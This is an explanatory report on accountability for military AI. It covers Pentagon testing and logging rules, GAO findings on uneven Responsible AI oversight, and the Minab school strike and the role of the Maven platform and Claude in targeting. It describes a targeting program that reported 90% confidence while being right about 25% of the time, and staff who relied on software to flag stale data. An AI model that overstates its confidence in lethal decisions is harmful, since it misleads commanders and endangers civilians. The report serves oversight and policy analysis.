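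After a system enters service, testers need to check whether its accuracy has fallen. Directive 505 requires intelligence agencies to look for unexpected changes in performance, either continuously or as often as each agency thinks necessary. After every update, the agency might ask the warehouse model the same 200 questions with known answers. It would also need new questions from time to time, because the port, the adversary's behaviour and the archive change.

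The public rules contain much less about testing explanations and logs. The closest provision is in the December 2025 amendments, which require standards for testing the transparency and accountability of models used for tasks such as translation and object detection, but the law doesn't define either term. A supplier could meet a loose standard with a clear model card, even if the system's explanations were wrong.

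Such tests are feasible. Testers could plant a leading phrase in a prompt and check whether the explanation reveals its effect, as researchers do with hints. They could delete a log entry to see whether the software notices. They could also replay a sample of logged queries. If the true rate of failed replays were 3%, the chance of seeing none in 100 attempts would be

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

If testers replayed 100 randomly chosen queries and none failed, that would be good evidence that fewer than about 3% of replays fail. None of the public texts requires such tests.

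### The targeting tool that was confidently wrong

A 2021 US Air Force test shows that changing the conditions can reveal an AI program's weaknesses. Major General Daniel Simpson described the test in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article from Defense One. An experimental program learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that looked down at a slant, and it performed well in those conditions. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles.

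Simpson estimated that the program was now right about 25% of the time, although it reported 90% confidence. Simpson blamed the training data. Armed forces often have many pictures from one angle and few from others, and they can't photograph an adversary's missiles whenever they like.

The evidence is one officer's rough account of one experimental program, so it can't show how common the problem was or how current systems perform. In this case, an output log would only have stored a score of 90% next to each wrong detection. A lineage record listing the sensor and angle of every training picture would have been more useful, because a tester could have seen that the program hadn't been trained on pictures from the new sensor. Somebody still had to run the program on pictures with known contents to learn that accuracy had fallen to about 25%.

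The accuracy of fielded systems also varies with conditions. Air Force Times reports Pentagon figures, first published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was right less than 30% of the time. The models may well have improved since then. An agency that recorded only the overall figure would mislead a commander about the system's reliability in bad weather.

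### What GAO found in ten projects

GAO's October report, requested by a Senate committee, is the most detailed public inspection of how the Pentagon applies its principles. GAO surveyed ten organisations about one AI project each. The organisations were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Defense Intelligence Agency, NGA, Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition, agentic AI, and tools for processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

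The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

| Question | Answers from the ten organisations |
|---|---|
| Do any requirements for the project match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will someone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes; three didn't know |
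| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | Six said yes; four said no |
| Does guidance establish an oversight body? | Nine had done this or begun to |
| Does guidance establish oversight activities? | Seven had taken steps |

The first answer matters most for traceability. Testers check a system against its requirements, so if auditable records aren't required, the system can pass without anyone looking at them. The other six projects may not have fully met the tenets, because a project could have one matching requirement and lack the rest.

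The four organisations that had identified no operational risks are also a concern. Their projects might carry little risk, or the staff might not have looked for any. Some projects were at an early stage, as Czyz told NPR, which could explain some of the uncertainty about monitoring. All ten organisations had taken at least one step towards meeting the governance tenet.

GAO warns that ten projects can't represent the whole department. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. The survey also relied on officials' accounts of their own projects. It shows that three offices didn't know whether anyone would monitor a system, but not whether monitoring at the other seven would catch a mistake.

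The Air Force complained in a written answer that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that summarises the report. The Marine Corps said that the Pentagon's Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems. A team working on a classified targeting model would then have to do without those tools or recreate them.

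GAO also found that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the Responsible AI programme, had little capacity to help. A 2023 memo authorised ten positions for this work, including an AI ethicist, but only three had been filled by February 2026, as *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports. CDAO said it was unlikely to fill the rest while it was restructuring. In April 2026, its records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort (45%) as unfinished.

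The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, four organisations had problems that they thought collaboration would have helped solve. For example, while the Air Force was setting up its own oversight, it struggled to find out how others were working. The council has resumed meeting, but it has no charter, and GAO warns that it could lapse again.

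GAO recommended that CDAO write a charter for the council and that it deal with its staffing needs. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce. The Pentagon agreed to both new recommendations by email. A GAO representative told NPR that it had implemented neither by 22 October, which was only eight days after publication. Neither recommendation would require a system to keep particular logs or give better explanations.

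The survey took place before the January 2026 strategy, so the strategy can't have caused the survey's results. They show the Pentagon's position when it began to speed up.

### What contracts leave out

An agency can most easily ask for a supplier's records before it signs the contract. For its April report, GAO examined 13 AI purchases by four departments, including four purchases by the Pentagon, and read 44 contracts and agreements.

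Maven is the clearest example. NGA officials told GAO that the Pentagon first paid for it without well-defined or documented requirements, because it wanted the technology as quickly as possible. NGA later found it couldn't hold suppliers to the weekly deliverables it needed. It is now adding measures of model performance before it awards the next contracts. It also held a two-day meeting on data rights with lawyers, programme staff and contracting staff, but still wanted more training afterwards.

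Civilian agencies had similar problems. The federal disaster agency, FEMA, couldn't share a damage-assessment model's outputs with other federal and state bodies because it hadn't obtained the necessary rights. In another purchase, FEMA saved time by using an existing contract, but couldn't require the supplier to run tests after the award. An intelligence agency could lose access to the warehouse model's evaluation results in the same way, though the supplier might be willing to provide them for an additional fee.

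The Pentagon can also use "other transaction" agreements, which mostly fall outside the normal purchasing rules. In July 2025 it signed such agreements, each worth up to $200 million, with four leading AI companies. These agreements appeal to companies that don't usually sell to the government, partly because they allow more flexibility over intellectual property. GAO has found that they risk reducing accountability and transparency, because officials must decide which protections to include instead of starting from standard clauses.

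None of the four departments was systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, so one office might not learn that another had left a clause out of a contract. GAO recommended that each department require this collection, and all four agreed. The December 2025 law should help the intelligence agencies because it calls for model contract terms that cover data rights and reduce dependence on proprietary information. But agency heads only have to consider using those terms.

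### The argument over speed

In a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, quoted by NPR, Hegseth argued that committees that take months or years are unacceptable and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, similarly said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", GovCIO Media reports.

Evidence suggests that the normal procurement process is too slow. Senior staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a standard contract can take two years to award, by which time the agency is no longer buying anything innovative. Army officials said that developing a system for five years and then maintaining it doesn't suit AI. A model that went through either process would be several generations behind when it arrived, and an adversary might already be using a newer one.

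Critics reply that speed has become a goal in itself. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* blames targeting failures on the Air Force's obsession with operating at a high tempo. EPIC is concerned that agencies no longer have concrete instructions for protecting people's rights. The American strike on an Iranian school in February 2026 has made the dispute more urgent.

A contributor to CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues that the task is to make governance work in practice rather than debate it in the abstract. Responsible AI began with a similar idea. According to GAO, the Pentagon expected in its 2022 plan that trustworthy systems would be adopted faster, because people hesitate to use a tool they don't trust.

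Some safeguards are much slower than others, though both sides tend to lump them together. Logging and well-configured attestation add very little delay, so the need for speed is a poor reason to skip either. Testing a model in unfamiliar conditions takes weeks, and reading six reports takes an analyst longer than a fast targeting team allows. A hurried programme is most likely to cut these slower safeguards, but the Air Force discovered its tool's 25% accuracy only because it tested the tool in unfamiliar conditions.

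The person who uses the system remains responsible after a waiver. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at US Central Command, told a panel that a commander will ultimately answer for a lethal strike, "not a machine or a software engineer". Before relying on the system's results, the commander therefore needs to know whether the Barrier Removal Board waived any tests. The system's release record should include the waiver, the name of the person who approved it and the untested conditions.

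## The Minab school strike and the records behind it

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an air strike destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US officials have told reporters that American forces carried out the strike and that military records still listed the building as part of a Revolutionary Guard base.

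### The strike and the unreleased investigation

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood inside the same outer wall as the base. It had been part of the base until the Iranians fenced it off and converted it more than ten years ago, according to an Associated Press reconstruction. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and teachers phoned parents to collect their children. Some children were still waiting when munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound and the school collapsed.

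The best-documented death toll comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts. AP reports that Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Many March reports, including The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), put the toll at 175 or more. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people. But AP gives 168 as state media's figure for all the dead, so the total of 182 may count the adults twice.

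The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The public knows of them only through officials who spoke to the press, most of them anonymously. In March, two officials told The Intercept that the preliminary finding was that the United States was responsible. A general from outside US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, then took over the investigation and submitted a report in April. CENTCOM has held it since. One official told Cohen that the delay was for further examination, which was needed because the failures went back years.

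The military normally assesses the damage from a notable strike in three stages, but Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered the third by early July. The first two stages, which analysts finished within a week, establish basic facts such as whether the strike hit its intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), go through all the imagery and other intelligence on the site, so it would have been the natural place to work out when the information on the school went out of date. An official said the separate investigation was meant to replace this stage, but one source said the two could have run at the same time.

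### What the Maven Smart System does

CENTCOM used the Maven Smart System, a software platform built by Palantir, to help plan and carry out the campaign. The system combines detections from the Maven image-recognition models described earlier with other data on one map, where staff can plan strikes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

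In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a target that a model has detected and compares the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said people had spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. The platform helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before.

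*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the system's language model was Anthropic's Claude, which quickly scans and summarises documents. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. CSIS credits the whole platform with a similar number of strikes, so The Decoder may have attributed the platform's output to Claude alone. None of these accounts reports that Claude picked out the school.

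The military probably didn't need AI to find the Minab base. Albergotti explains that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. The base would have been a deliberate target, which planners choose in advance, and had probably been on a list that the military compiled over decades. If so, the platform would mainly have displayed the existing entry and helped staff plan the attack.

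### How the school stayed on the target list

Satellite pictures from 2013 showed the school and the base as one compound, but pictures from 2016 showed a fence between the two and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Commercial images from 2018 also showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state television summary of an American report on the investigation.

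An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database that staff use to develop targets, so the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its entry, according to The Decoder's summary of Los Angeles Times reporting.

The main database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. The DIA is replacing it with a more automated system called MARS but is years behind schedule. GAO pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database.

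According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence, the entrance and the football pitch were already there, so its age can't fully explain the mistake. Either nobody looked at the imagery closely, or people looked and saw only the base they expected.

The Pentagon's software for developing targets also contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", according to CNN's sources, as reported by The New Arab. Analysts hadn't been able to update everything before the war began, though rechecking need not have taken long. If we assume half an hour for each of 1,000 targets, the work would have taken 500 hours, or two twelve-hour shifts for 21 people. A difficult site could take much longer.

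An official told AP that the people developing targets didn't know the building was a school. This is compatible with CNN's account, because an alert about an entry's age would not have shown the building's new use.

Other checks could have caught the error:

- **Target vetting** is an optional review of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder reports that it's unclear whether CENTCOM did it.
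- **A last look** at each target normally takes place 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewers who notice something odd can ask for software to compare old and new pictures. Experts told Albergotti that it was unclear whether anyone had asked.
- **The no-strike list** contains protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon office that was updating it, told AP that staff knew it was out of date. The updating stopped when Hegseth cut the office's size.
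- **An ordinary internet search** could have turned up the school, which appeared even in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti.

### People, software or both

Accounts of the cause have changed as the investigation has gone on.

| When | Who gave the account | Where they put the fault |
|---|---|---|
| March | Former officers and people familiar with the campaign, to Albergotti | The people who compiled the target list |
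| March | Officials, to The New York Times | Probably human error, and probably not new technology |
| July | Sources cited by Cohen | Commanders who bypassed warnings, and gaps in the target database |
| September | Officials cited by CCTV | Flawed intelligence, old imagery and too much reliance on AI |
| September | Palantir, also cited by CCTV | Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence |

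The September account comes from a Bloomberg report, which *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) also summarises. Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected the Maven platform to flag outdated or inconsistent information. This may have been an unusual form of automation bias, in which staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound.

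These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The March sources explained how people came to list a school as a military site, and reliance on the platform could explain why nobody caught the error later. The September account also benefited from a completed round of interviews. But its sources are anonymous too, and everyone involved has an interest in the answer. Military staff may prefer to blame the software, while its supplier may prefer to blame the data.

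The September account is harder to reconcile with the reported alerts. If the targeting software warned users about old data, it is odd that staff were still waiting for a warning from Maven. The alerts may have appeared in a different program and never carried over to Maven, which would require an engineering change. Or commanders may have dismissed them before other staff opened the target in Maven, in which case the remedy would lie with command.

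Palantir's reply may describe its contract fairly, but it leaves open whose job it was to check. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) takes a similar view in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, which discusses Minab alongside American strikes that killed civilians in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". GAO found that four of ten Pentagon AI projects had no requirements matching the department's own principles, which suggests that the Pentagon could also fail to ask for audit features.

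### What each kind of record could have shown

The military has published none of its records of the strike, so what they could have shown is a matter of inference. A minimal lineage record for the target, in the W3C notation used earlier, might look like this:

```
entity(old-imagery)
entity(target-entry)
entity(analyst-note-2019)
activity(site-classification)

used(site-classification, old-imagery)
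wasGeneratedBy(target-entry, site-classification)
```

Before the strike, an officer could have followed these lines from the target entry back to the old imagery and seen its age. The reported alerts suggest that the military already had that information. The officer would not have reached the analyst's note, because no line connects it to the target entry. To find the note, the officer would have had to search every database for records about the same place, which is different from tracing an entry's origin.

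Lineage would be more useful after the strike. Investigators could see who classified the site and who reviewed the entry without changing it. They could also trace any other targets that depended on the old imagery. CENTCOM was still attacking Iran, so identifying those targets could have prevented another mistake.

Runtime attestation would not have protected the school. It could have proved that the approved versions of Maven and Claude were running, but those versions would have displayed the same wrong entry. After the strike, it could help investigators rule out tampering or an unapproved update. It would also identify the versions they need for a replay, which matters because both parts of the system are changing. Palantir has since altered the platform, and President Trump has ordered federal agencies to move away from Claude within six months, according to CSIS.

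Logs could do the most to settle the dispute over fault. A sufficiently detailed log would show whether an alert about the school appeared, in which program, which account dismissed it, and whether anyone requested target vetting. If one account had dismissed 300 alerts in five minutes, or one a second, investigators could conclude that nobody had assessed them individually, although an approval record can't show what a commander knew or understood. Before the strike, a log would have helped only if the software had refused to release a target until somebody gave a reason for dismissing its alert. Even then, a commander in a hurry might have entered the same reason for every alert.

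The log would also have to reach someone independent. Cohen's sources said CENTCOM had "locked down" the information from interviews, with only a handful of officers allowed to see it. If an inspector general held hashes of the logs, CENTCOM couldn't alter the logs unnoticed, but it could still refuse to hand them over.

Even a correct explanation of the model's output might not have helped. Suppose Claude had summarised the target file and described the site as a Guard naval facility. A faithful explanation would have traced that description to the database entry, but a reviewer would still have needed to notice that the description relied on a single old entry, and then to doubt it.

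Investigators could learn more by replaying such a query with the 2019 note included. If the output then mentioned the conflict, the missing connection between databases would be the main fault on the software side. If it still described a naval facility, connecting the databases would not have been enough. This test is useful only if Claude processed the file, which investigators would have to confirm from the log.

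Provenance also matters for evidence from the scene. Cohen reports that Trump suggested, without offering evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated". A signed credential from the camera could have rebutted that suggestion, but it could not have shown whether somebody had planted the fragments.

### Changes to targeting and demands for disclosure

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

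An alert about a building's use improves on one about an entry's age. When much of a database is old, age alerts appear on so many entries that they hardly distinguish one from another. The Decoder reports that some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. An alert that a map lists a school at the site gives a commander a specific reason to stop. But if commanders bypassed the earlier alerts to save time, they could bypass the new ones too, and the published descriptions of the changes don't mention any rule against it.

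The platform also can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school and an analyst removes the target from the plan, the original entry may stay wrong until somebody edits it by hand, and another command could retrieve it in the meantime.

Within weeks of the strike, in March, more than 120 Democrats in Congress wrote to Hegseth about the use of AI in the Iran strikes and whether the Pentagon would investigate the attack on the school as a war crime, Albergotti reports. In July lawmakers demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Some two dozen Democratic senators argued in a letter that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, told AP that Congress hadn't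 received enough information and that he expected a full report.

An unclassified account could answer several of the open questions without exposing sources, including whether CENTCOM vetted the target and whether Maven displayed an alert. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, goes further, arguing for a rule that would require a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control.

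Hegseth has said the report will come out "when the appropriate time is right". Trump told reporters he hadn't read it and said "I don't think it was us", while CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.
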